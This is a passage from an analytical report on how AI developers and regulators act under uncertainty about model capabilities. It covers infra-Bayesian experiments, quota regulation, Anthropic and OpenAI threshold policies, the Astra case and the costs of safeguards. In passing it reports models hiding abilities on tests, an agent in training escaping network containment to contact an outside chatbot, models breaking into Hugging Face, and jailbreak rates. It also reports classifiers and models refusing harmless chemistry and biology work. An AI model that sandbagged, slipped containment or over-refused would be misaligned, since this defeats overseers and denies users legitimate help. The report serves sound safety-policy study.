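A person could avoid these reversals by letting their original plan influence how they update their beliefs, but Al-Najjar and Weinstein also object to this because money already spent would then affect later choices. Suppose that paying 3 in advance raises the payoff on a yellow ball from 0 to 10. A person who pays plans to bet on red if the ball isn't yellow, and one who doesn't pay plans to bet on black. Once both learn that the ball isn't yellow, they face the same bets with the same evidence, but they still choose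 differently because one of them has paid.

Siniscalchi accepts that ambiguity-averse people can behave in these ways but denies that it is irrational. In the urn example, the person avoids information to commit to a choice, because choosing early prevents a later switch. In his modified version of the example, information would raise the guaranteed payoff from 3.33 to 6.67 if the person could follow a binding plan. Without such a plan, the person expects to switch, and the gain disappears. Information can never hurt someone who can commit to any plan, since they can commit to ignoring it.

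His title refers to three things that people might want from a theory of choice: that it allow any attitude to ambiguity, that it make each choice depend only on what can still happen, and that it ensure people carry out their plans. No theory can fully provide all three. Siniscalchi's own approach gives up the third and has people choose the best plan that they will actually follow. Eran Hanany and Peter Klibanoff's approach, which Al-Najjar and Weinstein criticise with their sunk-cost example, gives up the second by letting choices depend on the original plan.

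Larry Epstein and Martin Schneider restrict the attitudes to ambiguity instead. In their recursive approach, the initial set of priors has to contain every combination of the possible chances of each test result and the possible updated probabilities after that result. In the refusal example, the developer would have to allow from the start for a 1.8% chance that the model is above the threshold. It would then restrict the model with or without the test, so it would have no reason to refuse the test. But it could not act on its well-supported estimate of 1%. It would also have to use the larger set even when nobody offered the test. Otherwise, it would still be better off, by its own standards, without the offer.

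Much of the disagreement is about what people should do when they notice they will reverse a plan. Al-Najjar and Weinstein think most would reconsider their aversion to ambiguity. They argue that a smoker who throws away cigarettes is guarding against a physical craving, whereas a set of priors is a mental construct that a person can revise. Siniscalchi answers that a person may reflect on their preferences and decide to keep them, and that calling that decision irrational only expresses a different preference.

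The objection matters more in practice for an AI developer than this reply suggests. A developer might decline a test because it expects to overreact to the result or because it is afraid of bad news, and an outsider cannot easily tell which. But the developer can solve the problem without giving up its caution if it can credibly commit to a release rule before the test. Al-Najjar and Weinstein also accept that ambiguity aversion is rational when an opponent can manipulate the odds, so their criticism is weaker where a model might hide its abilities in response to the release policy.

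### Experiments with a worst-case learner

Infra-Bayesianism is a learning theory, developed in AI alignment research, for agents whose hypotheses do not include an accurate description of the world. An agent can assign ordinary probabilities to some questions and decline to assign any to others, and it judges each action by its lowest expected value across the possibilities it has left open. Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) built a small working version of such an agent in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*.

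The infra-Bayesian update rule is meant to keep the agent's choices consistent with its original plan. When an observation rules out some possibilities, a Bayesian agent drops them, but an infra-Bayesian agent adds the value it would have received in them to its later calculations. When Aryal and colleagues gave both agents the same single probability distribution, the two behaved identically.

They then tested the agent on bandit problems, in which an agent repeatedly chooses between options, or "arms", with unknown rewards. In one problem, the chance of a reward was between 30% and 70% for the first arm and between 40% and 80% for the second. An unknown, possibly hostile process could change the chances within these ranges at every step. The infra-Bayesian agent always chose the second arm, which guaranteed an average reward of at least 0.4. It would have done so even if the first arm had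 given higher rewards many times in a row, because past rewards don't help predict the next step if an opponent can change the odds.

The comparison with Bayesian agents in this problem is weak evidence for the infra-Bayesian rule, because those agents started certain of one extreme combination of chances. Aryal and colleagues point out that a Bayesian agent that spread its probability evenly would also have chosen the second arm.

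In another experiment, the agents had to learn which of two arms gave a reward 70% of the time and which did so 30% of the time. The 70% arm also occasionally gave a reward of −1,000 in a "risky" world, but not in a "safe" one. The infra-Bayesian agent assigned ordinary probabilities to which arm was the 70% arm, but none to whether the world was risky. The Bayesian agents used a prior for both.

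| Share of worlds that were risky | Agent | Catastrophe rate | Median regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian with a prior of 99% | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian with a prior of 1% | 65% | 609.6 |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 0% | 39.6 |
| 1% | Bayesian with a prior of 1% | 1.5% | 0.4 |

Regret here is how far the expected result falls short of what the best policy would achieve for someone who knew which world they were in. The Bayesian agents in the table always chose the arm that looked best at the time. A version that explored by acting on randomly drawn hypotheses did only slightly better with the wrong prior, with a catastrophe rate of 64.5%.

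The infra-Bayesian agent avoided the losses from a badly wrong prior without needing the correct one. In mostly safe worlds, however, its median regret was 39.6, about 100 times that of the Bayesian agent and equal to the loss from choosing the worse arm 99 times. The infra-Bayesian agent learned which arm gave the higher reward and then avoided it, because that arm would be the trap if the world were risky.

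The experiment used only very low and very high priors, which makes the difference between the two approaches look larger than it might be at other priors. Based on the reported figures, pulling the trap arm loses 9.6 on average in a risky world, while pulling the better arm gains 0.4 in a safe one. A Bayesian agent that knew which arm gave the higher reward and considered only the next pull would therefore avoid that arm whenever it put the chance of a risky world above 4%. An agent with a prior of 10% would probably have behaved much like the infra-Bayesian one.

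These problems were also very simple, with two arms and no lasting effects of one choice on later ones. The trap did not change with the agent's policy, so the experiment did not test how an agent learns about a model that hides its abilities.

### A regulator that knows less than the developer

Further training often gives a developer information that outsiders lack. Koh and Sanguanmoo ask how a regulator should respond if it doesn't know what the developer might learn. In their model, a firm chooses how far to develop a technology that is either beneficial or harmful. Each further step helps society if the technology is beneficial and hurts it otherwise. The firm learns privately along the way and can stop at any point. It is more willing to take risks than the regulator, perhaps because others would suffer much of the harm.

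The regulator can tax, subsidise or forbid each level of development. It chooses the policy with the best guaranteed result across every way the firm might learn. In the 2024 version of the paper, this policy is a fixed fee for taking part, no further charge as development continues, and a hard quota on development. The regulator charges the fee because it values revenue. In a November 2025 revision, Koh and Sanguanmoo assume that the regulator cares only about the technology's effects, and the policy is then the quota without the fee.

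The proof of the revised result has two steps. First, no policy can guarantee more than the regulator could achieve by choosing the level of development itself, because the firm might learn nothing that the regulator doesn't know. Second, the quota provides that guarantee, because the firm's private information can only improve the outcome. If the firm stops short of the quota, it must have become pessimistic, and the regulator, being more cautious, would also want to stop if it had the same information. If the firm continues to the quota, the result is the same as if the regulator had chosen the level directly.

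A tax on each step could make the firm stop when the regulator would want it to continue, and a subsidy could make it continue despite bad news. The hard quota protects against what Koh and Sanguanmoo call weak optimism, in which the firm becomes confident enough to continue but the regulator, with the same information, would stop. The regulator cannot distinguish this from well-founded optimism, so the quota has to apply in both cases.

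The payoff table shows how a company's private test can make society worse off unless the company's use of the result is limited. Suppose the prior is 10% and the company bears only half of the harm. The company would then release the model fully at any probability below about 3.2%, while society would prefer restricted release above 1.6%. Without a test, the company restricts the model, which is worth 5.5 to society. Now suppose the company has a private test that detects 70% of the models above the threshold and never raises a false alarm. When the test finds nothing, the probability falls just below the company's cutoff, so it releases the model fully. The average value to society drops to 3.3. If the regulator forbids full release, the company restricts the models that pass and holds the others, and the average value is 6.1, higher than without the test.

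Koh and Sanguanmoo find that, under many policies without a hard limit, the worst way for the firm to learn is one where bad news sometimes arrives, and its absence makes the firm just optimistic enough to keep going. They think this is realistic for technologies whose harms are rare and extreme, because the absence of a disaster is mildly reassuring. In one of their examples, the firm pays a tax in proportion to development, and the regulator has a risk-aversion coefficient of 2. As the technology's potential grows, society's worst-case payoff levels off at about −3 if the firm's coefficient is 1.6, but falls without limit if it is 1.4.

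This complicates the case for releasing a model in stages to gather evidence. Koh and Sanguanmoo quote Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, who argues that the best way to make an AI system safe is to release it gradually and learn from experience. They reply that without strict limits, a little learning can be worse than none. Their policy still uses stages, but the quota rises or falls only with the regulator's beliefs, so a firm may not go further just because it has grown more confident. Drug trials in the United States work similarly. A company gives a drug to more people in each phase, and either the company or the regulator can stop the trial.

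The regulator has no reason to change this policy partway through, which avoids the temptation behind the ratchet effect. If the firm stops early, the regulator can infer that the regulator would have wanted to stop too. If the firm reaches the quota and asks to continue, the regulator still can't rule out weak optimism. If development proceeds in a finite number of steps and the regulator is also unsure how much risk the firm will accept, this is the only policy that gives the best guarantee and that the regulator could carry out without committing to it in advance.

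Koh and Sanguanmoo compare their quota to regulatory sandboxes, programmes that let companies try new products under relaxed rules and fixed limits. The theory doesn't show that existing sandboxes work, and Allen (2025), in *Regulatory Sandboxes*, finds little empirical evidence on whether they are good policy after a decade of use. The available evidence suggests that sandboxes benefit the participating companies, but does not establish whether anyone else benefits from the innovations. Koh and Sanguanmoo suggest that some regulators in effect subsidised the companies they had selected, which their model implies regulators should not do.

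A Bayesian regulator could in principle do better than the robust policy, but it would need probabilities for every way the firm might learn. Koh and Sanguanmoo argue that the gain would be small. If the regulator learns quickly, it soon adjusts its quota to the truth. If it learns slowly, it would also impose a hard limit, provided its prior is spread widely enough over what the firm might learn and how much risk the firm will accept. They don't claim that planning for the worst case is usually a good guide to policy, and they leave open how strict the limit should be.

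The analysis assumes that the firm and regulator start with the same prior, that the firm knows everything the regulator knows, and that both interpret their evidence correctly. These assumptions are doubtful for an AI model that can hide its abilities. The policy protects the regulator from what the firm might learn, but not from being misled by its own evidence. If a model underperforms on the regulator's tests and the regulator does not account for this, the quota will rise when it should not. A fixed quota would avoid that mistake, but the regulator would also lose the benefit of accurate results.

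Even a fixed quota can fail if an AI model's hidden capabilities mislead the firm. The guarantee requires that a firm stop early only when stopping is also better for society. If dangerous AI models pass every test while some harmless ones set off false alarms, the firm will stop work on harmless models and continue with dangerous ones until it reaches the quota. Training is also hard to fit into Koh and Sanguanmoo's main model, in which a technology is either harmful or beneficial from the start. They extend it to a harmful technology that a breakthrough can make safe, but training can also push an AI model above a capability threshold.

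## How developers set cautious capability assumptions

A developer that plans for the plausible maximum has to decide which capabilities are plausible. Tests alone cannot settle this, because they show only the minimum a model can do. If the developer assumed the model had every ability nobody had disproved, it would learn nothing from testing. It would also have no reason to prefer one safeguard to another, since a model that could do anything could defeat any monitor. Even withholding the model from release would not be enough, because someone might steal it. Anthropic (2026) quotes a report by the research organisation RAND, which found that security strong enough to stop the top-priority operations of the most capable hacking organisations is "currently not possible".

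Developers limit how capable they assume a model to be. They consider who might misuse the model and how hard those people would try, compare it with earlier models, and leave a safety margin for what they may have missed.

### Matching the attacker's effort

Anthropic's first policy, from 2023, required evaluators to use 1% of compute for elicitation. In October 2024, the company instead required them to match the effort it expects from potential adversaries. It explains that specific methods can become outdated as research advances.

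In the current policy, one threshold for chemical and biological weapons concerns people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree. A higher threshold concerns a well-resourced team, such as one with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from leading programmes, that wants to develop a novel weapon. These descriptions of adversaries limit what evaluators have to look for. A trial with novices provides little evidence about the higher threshold, because an expert may get much more out of the same model.

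Evaluators sometimes draw out less of a model's capability than even a modest attacker could. Anthropic reviewed its first year under the policy in October 2024, and its change log (Anthropic, 2026) lists several shortcomings. Some evaluations had lacked chain-of-thought prompting, in which the model writes out its reasoning before it answers, or best-of-N sampling, which keeps the best of several attempts. Ordinary users can apply both techniques. Anthropic thought the risk of substantial under-elicitation was low, but it began to track such gaps systematically.

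Shah and colleagues at Google DeepMind remark that it may be too conservative to require evaluators to get more out of a model than any attacker could. The most skilled attackers are few, and some of them could do much of the work without a model. But a developer tests a model for weeks, while users may spend years finding and sharing new ways to prompt it. To match attackers' effort, the developer has to forecast the methods they will use over the whole time the model is available. If the forecast is wrong, the developer can withdraw the model or add restrictions, but these measures don't help once somebody has stolen or published the weights.

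### Comparison with earlier models

A developer can also start from a model it has already assessed and estimate how much more the new one could plausibly do. Rules on how often to test are based on this reasoning. Anthropic's 2024 policy called for a comprehensive assessment whenever effective compute had grown fourfold, or after six months of accumulated improvements to a finished model. Effective compute includes better training methods as well as more computing power, so a developer that triples both its computing power and the efficiency of its methods has increased its effective compute ninefold.

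Comparison helps most when the earlier model was far below the threshold. In February 2026, Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its threshold for automating AI research, but said that confidently ruling this out was becoming harder and required more subjective judgement than it would like. When it launched Opus 4.5, the company had promised to write a sabotage risk report for every later frontier model that was clearly more capable. It thus met part of the threshold's requirements without finding that a model had crossed it.

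Small steps can also add up. After ten successive improvements of 10%, a model is 2.6 times as capable as the original, although comparing each model with the one before it would never have looked alarming. The developer can catch this growth by comparing each new model with the last one it assessed thoroughly, even if it has released several others since.

### Safety margins

A safety margin is a gap between a model's measured capability and the level at which safeguards become necessary. Under Anthropic's first policy, tests were supposed to give a warning while a model still needed six times its current effective compute to reach that level. Since effective compute could grow fourfold before the next assessment, a factor of only 1.5 remained for everything else, including any ability that the evaluators had failed to elicit.

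To design such a test, evaluators have to know how a model with six times the effective compute would perform. In the October 2024 review, Anthropic admitted that its techniques could not predict this confidently, so it had not explicitly designed its evaluations in one field to establish the buffer. It had relied on empirical observations and rough estimates instead. The company considered the risk minimal while capabilities improved smoothly with scale, but accepted that it might need quantitative predictions later.

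The revised policy dropped the sixfold figure and called for informal estimates of how further scaling and research would affect performance. It also required an affirmative case that a model was sufficiently far from each threshold. Nobody could calculate the sixfold figure, so dropping it removed a false claim to precision, but it also made the policy harder to enforce. An outsider could have asked for evidence of a sixfold gap, but has no agreed way to decide whether a model is "sufficiently far" from a threshold.

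The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which companies can voluntarily follow to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, asks signatories to include a safety margin when they decide whether a risk is acceptable. The margin has to suit the risk and allow for under-elicitation, the accuracy of similar assessments in the past, improvements in the model after the assessment, and users getting around safeguards. The code does not say how large the margin should be. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (Raman, Madkour and colleagues, 2025) recommends "adequate margins of safety" where estimates of risk are uncertain, but it does not set a size either.

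A developer could in principle work out the size of a margin from how much its tests tend to miss, but Bova and colleagues found that amount difficult to infer from real evaluations. Until someone can measure it, the size of the margin, like a prior, depends mainly on the developer's judgement.

### Acting on "cannot rule out"

A developer that cannot show that a model is below a capability threshold can apply the safeguards for models above it. Anthropic's policy in 2025 required stronger protection if a model had reached a threshold, or if the company had not yet determined that the model was sufficiently far below one.

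Anthropic used this rule for Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. It released the model under its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) standard before it had finished assessing it against the threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic had decided that the previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, did not need stronger protection, but had warned that models in the near future might. It justified the decision on Opus 4 by citing the pace of progress and the benefit of testing the protections before it needed them. The announcement contained no test scores.

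The new measures included classifiers (separate AI models that block a narrow range of weapons-related requests and answers) and more than 100 security controls. One control limited how fast data could leave the company's systems, so a thief would need a long time to copy a model's very large weights and might be caught. Anthropic reserved the right to relax the protections if it later concluded that Opus 4 was below the threshold. In February 2026, it was still substantially uncertain whether some of its models had definitively passed the thresholds they had approached, and it was still improving the ASL-3 protections. Its current policy commits it to maintaining those protections or replacing them with ones at least as robust.

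OpenAI made a similar decision two months after the release of Opus 4. In June 2025 it had described the safeguards it was preparing as its models approached the High threshold in biology. In July it released ChatGPT agent, a system that could operate a computer for its user, and treated it as having High capability in biology and chemistry. The company acknowledged it had no definitive evidence that the system could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm, but activated the safeguards as a precaution.

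In February 2026, OpenAI extended this approach to cybersecurity with GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model. It was the first model the company treated as High in that field, again without definitive evidence that it had reached the threshold. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the company has strengthened its cyber safeguards with each launch since then. By August 2026, OpenAI had assessed later models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, as High. Those assessments make the earlier precaution look reasonable, but they do not show that GPT-5.3-Codex had crossed the threshold.

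In all three cases the company released the model, with restrictions and security measures that it had already built or nearly finished as the precaution. A developer can tolerate being wrong about a threshold fairly often when the response is this mild, but at a higher threshold the same rule can stop a company's own research.

### Astra

On August 7, 2026, OpenAI warned that it could not rule out the Critical level in cybersecurity for Astra, based on several days of internal evaluations and expert judgement. Because a Critical model needs safeguards during development, OpenAI had to act before release.

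OpenAI paused some of its work on Astra because of stricter requirements, including isolated test environments, restricted access to networks and tools, and stronger protection for the model's weights. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) described the pause as possibly the first time a leading AI company had committed to slowing work on its own model because of cyber concerns.

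The uncertain rating also led OpenAI to monitor the model more widely. Before August 7, the new monitoring was mandatory for reinforcement learning and evaluations that involved tools. Afterwards it covered every use of Astra with tools. The monitoring also has a "cannot rule out" rule for alerts. If an alert suggests that a model has violated a critical security boundary, OpenAI expects staff to pause the activity unless they can establish conclusively within 30 minutes that the alert is a false alarm.

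OpenAI paused other work in the same months for different reasons:

| Date in 2026 | What had happened | What OpenAI paused or restarted |
|---|---|---|
| July | OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face | Paused research runs in which frontier models could execute code or use tools with internet access |
| August 7 | OpenAI could not rule out that Astra was Critical | Paused Astra work that did not meet the stricter controls |
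| August 18 | Many Astra workloads were still waiting for secure environments | Announced that it had paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks, and kept its largest planned run on hold |
| August 28 | New safety and security requirements were in place | Restarted the largest run |
| September 1 | OpenAI found that Astra met the Critical threshold | Prepared a release with restricted cyber functions, and kept some smaller experimental runs on hold |
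| September 20 | An agent in training reached an outside chatbot | Paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until October 1 |

The two-week pause followed the Hugging Face break-in, which did not involve Astra, so not all of the delay was a response to Astra's possible capability. The last pause was a response to a containment failure. According to the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), an agent used a gap in the network's address system to send an external chatbot a question. The monitoring system detected this within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, but OpenAI took about two and a half hours to stop the work. The company has since built a central control that stops a model's output within 35 seconds of an order.

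By September 1, OpenAI had much stronger evidence about Astra. The model scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known vulnerabilities into working attacks. OpenAI was concerned that test material might have been in Astra's training data, a problem known as contamination, so it built a new test from 20 serious vulnerabilities that had become public between June and August. All were in V8, which runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser. Astra succeeded much more often than GPT-5.6 Sol and used far less output. It also found and used two previously unknown flaws during the test.

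Experts then led tests against a well-protected browser and operating system. Astra found previously unknown vulnerabilities in both. It combined some into an attack that broke out of the browser's protections when the browser opened a file. It used others in an attack that gave an ordinary user full control of the operating system. OpenAI concluded that Astra met the Critical threshold.

One way to meet that threshold requires exploits for "many" hardened systems. The published examples involve only a few, so readers must rely on OpenAI's judgement that the ability extends to many others. Even so, this is the only one of the four cases in which the company later found that the same model had crossed the threshold, and OpenAI did so within 25 days. Evaluators can let a model attack real software on an isolated computer, where one success proves the ability, but they cannot safely test whether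 a novice could build and release a biological weapon. A precaution in biology may therefore go unconfirmed for years.

Despite this finding, OpenAI planned to release Astra soon, with advanced cyber work limited at first to a small group of testers. It judged that its safeguards sufficiently minimised the risk of severe harm. When OpenAI tested attempts to get around those safeguards, Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden cyber requests, compared with 59% for Sol. Classifiers and account monitoring provided further protection, but OpenAI did not estimate how much risk remained with all these safeguards in place.

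### Anthropic's zone of ambiguity

Anthropic used its capability thresholds to guide its own decisions, and planned to use evidence that a model had crossed one to persuade other developers and governments to act too. In February 2026, the company said this plan had largely failed because it could not tell clearly enough when a model had crossed a threshold.

Anthropic gave biology as an example of what it called the "zone of ambiguity". Its models passed most of the tests that it could run quickly, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but those tests were not enough to show that the risk was high. The company supported a large laboratory trial to learn more, and the results were ambiguous. Such trials also take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they end.

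A worst-case assumption lets a company act while it is still uncertain whether a model is dangerous. It gives others much less reason to follow, because a statement that a danger is possible is weak evidence that it is likely. Anthropic took precautions itself, but found that its uncertainty weakened its public case.

Anthropic also expected precautions to become much harder. It had introduced the ASL-3 measures at reasonable cost, but thought the safeguards for higher levels might be impossible without help from governments or other developers. A company that kept treating uncertain capabilities as dangerous would eventually have to stop development, perhaps while its competitors continued. Anthropic argued that this could make the world less safe, because the developers with the weakest protections would determine how fast AI advanced.

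The rewritten policy therefore separated what Anthropic would do alone from what it recommended for the whole industry, and dropped the earlier commitment to pause whenever safeguards were inadequate. Under version 3.4, from July 2026, Anthropic commits to delaying a highly capable model in two cases. In the first, Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, and it cannot make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. In the second, every competitor with such a model can make that argument, and Anthropic's own risk reduction falls short of theirs. Anthropic may still pause in other circumstances but has not committed to doing so.

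Anthropic publishes a Risk Report on its models every three to six months. For each threat, the company has to assess the risk that remains after safeguards and explain whether the benefits justify it. If the argument for going ahead depends heavily on the claim that other companies' models already pose similar risks, both Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body, have to approve the report.

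The comparison of risks with benefits brings the policy closer to the Bayesian approach. Anthropic also said the new reports "quantify risk", but the policy requires reasoning and conclusions about the level of risk, not a numerical probability. An author could describe a risk as "low" and still meet the requirement.

The policy also keeps parts of the worst-case approach. Its sabotage threshold applies once it is "plausible" that an AI system could carry out sabotage that greatly raises the odds of a later catastrophe, so even a remote possibility requires the developer to make an argument. While the risk is merely plausible, that argument can be fairly simple and rest on what the model cannot do. As the risk becomes harder to rule out, the developer needs more evidence, such as monitoring and tests of the model's tendency to deceive.

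Anthropic has had particular trouble defining its threshold for automated AI research. One way to cross it is for AI progress to reach twice both the expected rate and the fastest rate sustained over at least three generations of models without much help from AI. It must also be plausible that automation caused much of the increase, and the trend must seem likely to lead to still faster progress. Doubling the rate means achieving two years' progress in one, so ninefold annual growth would become 81-fold.

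METR estimated how much progress inside Anthropic had sped up, and a doubling falls well inside the estimate's uncertainty interval. Even with a numerical threshold, it can be unclear whether the threshold has been crossed if nobody can measure the quantity precisely enough.

### Criticism from MIRI

*Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, by Collman, Rogero and Brewer, makes a more basic criticism of these policies. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that warns of human extinction from advanced AI, published it in a series that gives authors' own views. The three examined frameworks from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI dating from December 2023 to March 2025. They argue that none provides for assigning probabilities to anything, and that several treat the ability measured in tests as the model's actual ability.

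They illustrate the second point by inserting missing words into the companies' sentences. They add "we believe" where Anthropic described a level of protection as appropriate for its current models, and "we assess to" where Google DeepMind referred to models that pose a risk. The companies' wording makes it easy to forget that a test can miss something. OpenAI's 2023 framework let the company investigate and overrule a worrying result that it thought was a false alarm, but included no way to detect a missed danger.

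The same framework called for new tests whenever effective compute had more than doubled. Collman and colleagues object that this assumes a smaller increase, such as 50%, can never unlock a dangerous ability. Google DeepMind also assumes gradual progress and bases its plausible maximum on that assumption. The critics complain that companies do not estimate how likely such an assumption is to fail.

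They want each developer to publish its estimate of the total risk it creates, the reliability of its safeguards, the rates of false alarms and missed dangers in its tests, and the amount of risk it is willing to accept. The developer should also explain how it reached each figure and show wide uncertainty where understanding is poor. They think even a guess is useful, because others can criticise it and the developer can improve it.

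Part of the criticism is now out of date, because OpenAI replaced its 2023 framework in April 2025 and Anthropic has since rewritten its policy. It is also hard to say that the companies treated measured ability as actual ability in their decisions on Opus 4, ChatGPT agent, GPT-5.3-Codex and Astra, because they strengthened the safeguards for each model before establishing that it was over the threshold.

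The complaint about probabilities has proved more accurate. The company did not say in any of the four cases how likely it was that the model had crossed the threshold. Collman and colleagues noticed this problem in Google DeepMind's framework, where "cannot rule out" might mean a particular level of confidence or only that the chance is not zero, which would be true of every model. Without a stated probability, an outsider cannot tell whether OpenAI would have paused work on Astra at 1%, or only at 30%.

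If OpenAI had given a figure on August 7, people could have compared it with the finding on September 1. One comparison would prove little, but a series would begin to show whether the company's judgements were calibrated.

A company that wants to release a model has a reason to publish a low estimate, and with so few settled cases it would be hard to show that the estimate was wrong. Collman and colleagues suspect that companies already avoid honest estimates because these would reveal an unacceptable level of risk. The researchers still want companies to publish their estimates, or at least to share them in closed sessions with auditors and regulators who can stop dangerous work.

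Companies also tend to leave dangers they do not yet understand out of their policies, a problem that better estimates of known abilities would not solve. Anthropic's 2025 policy recognised that highly persuasive models might be dangerous, but made no commitments about them because the company did not understand the ability well enough. OpenAI's current criteria have a similar effect. According to *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI tracks an ability only if its risk is plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either immediate or irreversible. Sandbagging did not meet all these criteria, so OpenAI put it in a separate research category. Requiring a risk to be measurable makes thresholds practical, but it can exclude the abilities that developers are most uncertain about.

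### Thresholds based on risk

A capability threshold indicates when a model is dangerous, but not how dangerous it is. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 AI companies promised to define the point at which severe risks would become intolerable. Several researchers have since proposed defining that point by expected harm.

Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, show how this might work for cyberattacks. For each type of attack, they multiply the number of attempts in a year (N) by the chance that an attempt succeeds (P) and the average harm from a success (h). The harm due to AI is the difference that the model makes, added up over all types of attack:

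Additional harm = sum over attack types of [(N × P × h with AI) − (N × P × h without AI)]

They then multiply the result by a figure that depends on how the developer releases the model. The figure is 1 for access through a public service, lower for restricted access, and often higher for published weights, because anyone can copy and modify them.

Suppose criminals make 1,000 attempts a year, 2% succeed, and each success causes $5 million in harm, for a total of $100 million. If a model doubles the number of attempts and raises the success rate to 3%, the total becomes $300 million, so the additional harm is $200 million. A restricted release with a multiplier of 0.1 would reduce the additional harm to $20 million, and published weights with a multiplier of 3 would increase it to $600 million. In the payoff table used in earlier sections, restrictions cut the harm from 200 to 15, a multiplier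 of 0.075.

Google DeepMind's cyber threshold refers to additional expected harm, whereas OpenAI's refers to what a model can do. A model could therefore reach OpenAI's High level without triggering Google DeepMind's threshold. Anthropic still evaluates its models' cyber abilities, but its policy has had no cyber threshold since February 2026, so a cautious estimate of those abilities cannot trigger one.

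The figures are much less certain than the formula. Anterola and colleagues start from an estimate that cybercrime causes about $500 billion in harm a year, with a 90% interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. They chose the success rates, numbers of attacks and release multipliers as illustrations. Modest errors about the model's ability at each stage of an attack could also compound and change the answer a great deal. If an attack has five stages and each succeeds 70% of the time, the whole attack succeeds 17% of the time. If the model raises each stage's success rate to 80%, the whole attack succeeds 33% of the time.

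Anterola and colleagues found too little evidence to propose a number for biological weapons. Raman and colleagues also note that risk estimates for rare or novel catastrophes may produce a very broad plausible range and no clear line. Anterola and colleagues therefore use risk estimates to decide where capability thresholds should be, as Koessler and colleagues did earlier. The developer can still decide whether to release a model by comparing it with a threshold, and they do not want their cyber calculation to make that decision.

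### Margins and best estimates in other industries

A developer that estimates risk by multiplying the number of attacks, the success rate and the harm per successful attack can lose track of its best estimate if it chooses each value cautiously. If it sets all three at three times their most likely values, the result is 27 times what the most likely values would give. A reader who sees only the final figure cannot tell how much of it comes from caution.

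Nuclear regulators have dealt with a similar problem. To license a reactor in the United States, an operator has to show that the fuel would not overheat if the reactor lost its coolant. The rules originally required calculations with deliberately pessimistic assumptions. Since 1988, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission has also accepted realistic calculations if the operator estimates their uncertainty and shows a high probability that the reactor would stay within the limits, such as a maximum of about 1,200°C for the metal tubes that hold the fuel. With realistic calculations, reviewers can inspect the best estimate, its uncertainty and the limit.

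Collman and colleagues give NASA as another example, since it often publishes both its estimate of the chance of catastrophic failure and the level at which it would stop. They also describe a petroleum industry practice in which a company formally records each known risk with either a plan to reduce it or a manager's explicit acceptance of it. After an accident or near miss, investigators look for risks missing from the record.

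An AI developer could use the same arrangement for capability by publishing its best estimate of the chance that a model is above a threshold, the range it considers plausible, and the point in that range at which it acts. The developer could still be just as cautious. For example, OpenAI could have paused the same work on Astra while stating whether it thought the Critical level was likely.

Reactor engineers can check their calculations against experiments that simulate a loss of coolant. The closest AI developers can come is to retest old models with better tools, as Project Naptime did. A developer that did this routinely would have some evidence for the size of its safety margin, but only from models weaker than the one it was about to release.

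## What overestimating and underestimating capability have cost

A developer can retest old models to find out how far off its estimates were, but to choose a safety margin, it also needs to know the consequences of each kind of error. A developer that overestimates a model pays for unnecessary safeguards and deprives users of useful help, while one that underestimates a model leaves people exposed to harm that stronger safeguards would have prevented.

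The burden of a safeguard results from overestimation only if the model was below the capability threshold. OpenAI concluded that Astra was above the threshold, so the restrictions on Astra did not result from overestimation, although milder ones might have been enough. When Anthropic applied safeguards to Claude Opus 4, it had not determined whether the model was above the threshold. Figures for the burden of safeguards are therefore upper bounds on the burden caused by overestimation.

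### Blocked requests and added computing

The most detailed figures are for the classifiers that Anthropic uses to block help with weapons. In Anthropic's automated tests, the first version, from 2025, cut the success rate of jailbreaks (prompts written to get around a model's safety training) from 86% to 4.4%. But according to *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), it also increased computing costs by 23% and refused 0.38% of production traffic, which made it less practical to deploy.

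The second version, from January 2026, runs a lightweight check on every exchange and sends only the suspicious ones to a more powerful classifier. Anthropic puts the extra computing at about 1%, and *Constitutional Classifiers++* reports a refusal rate of 0.05% on production traffic. Out of a million requests, the new system would refuse 500, compared with 3,800 for the old one. These are the developer's own figures, and they include any refusals that correctly stopped a dangerous request. They also give equal weight to a refusal that might delay a user by a few seconds and one that might set them back a week.

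An average over all traffic doesn't show which users are wrongly refused most often. The first version of the classifiers, described in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), wrongly flagged 1.5% of the chemistry questions in MMLU, a general exam-style benchmark, but 26% of those in GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. A working chemist would probably have met far more refusals than the average customer. Larger classifiers generally made fewer of these mistakes at the same level of protection, so some of the mistakes came from the classifiers' limited ability.

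Models also differ in how often they refuse harmless work. *BioFirewall* (2026) tested Claude models on screening biological sequences for hazards, which is itself a safety measure. Claude Sonnet 5 refused to engage with 83% of the toxins and 38% of the harmless sequences. Claude Opus 4.8 refused a similar share of the toxins, 76%, but only 6.6% of the harmless sequences. Claude Haiku 4.5 refused none of either. The task was unusually sensitive, so these rates are a poor guide to ordinary use. But Sonnet refused harmless sequences almost six times as often as Opus, despite a similar refusal rate for toxins. The amount of harmless work lost to caution therefore depends heavily on how well a safeguard distinguishes harmless material from hazards.

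### Restricted access and delay

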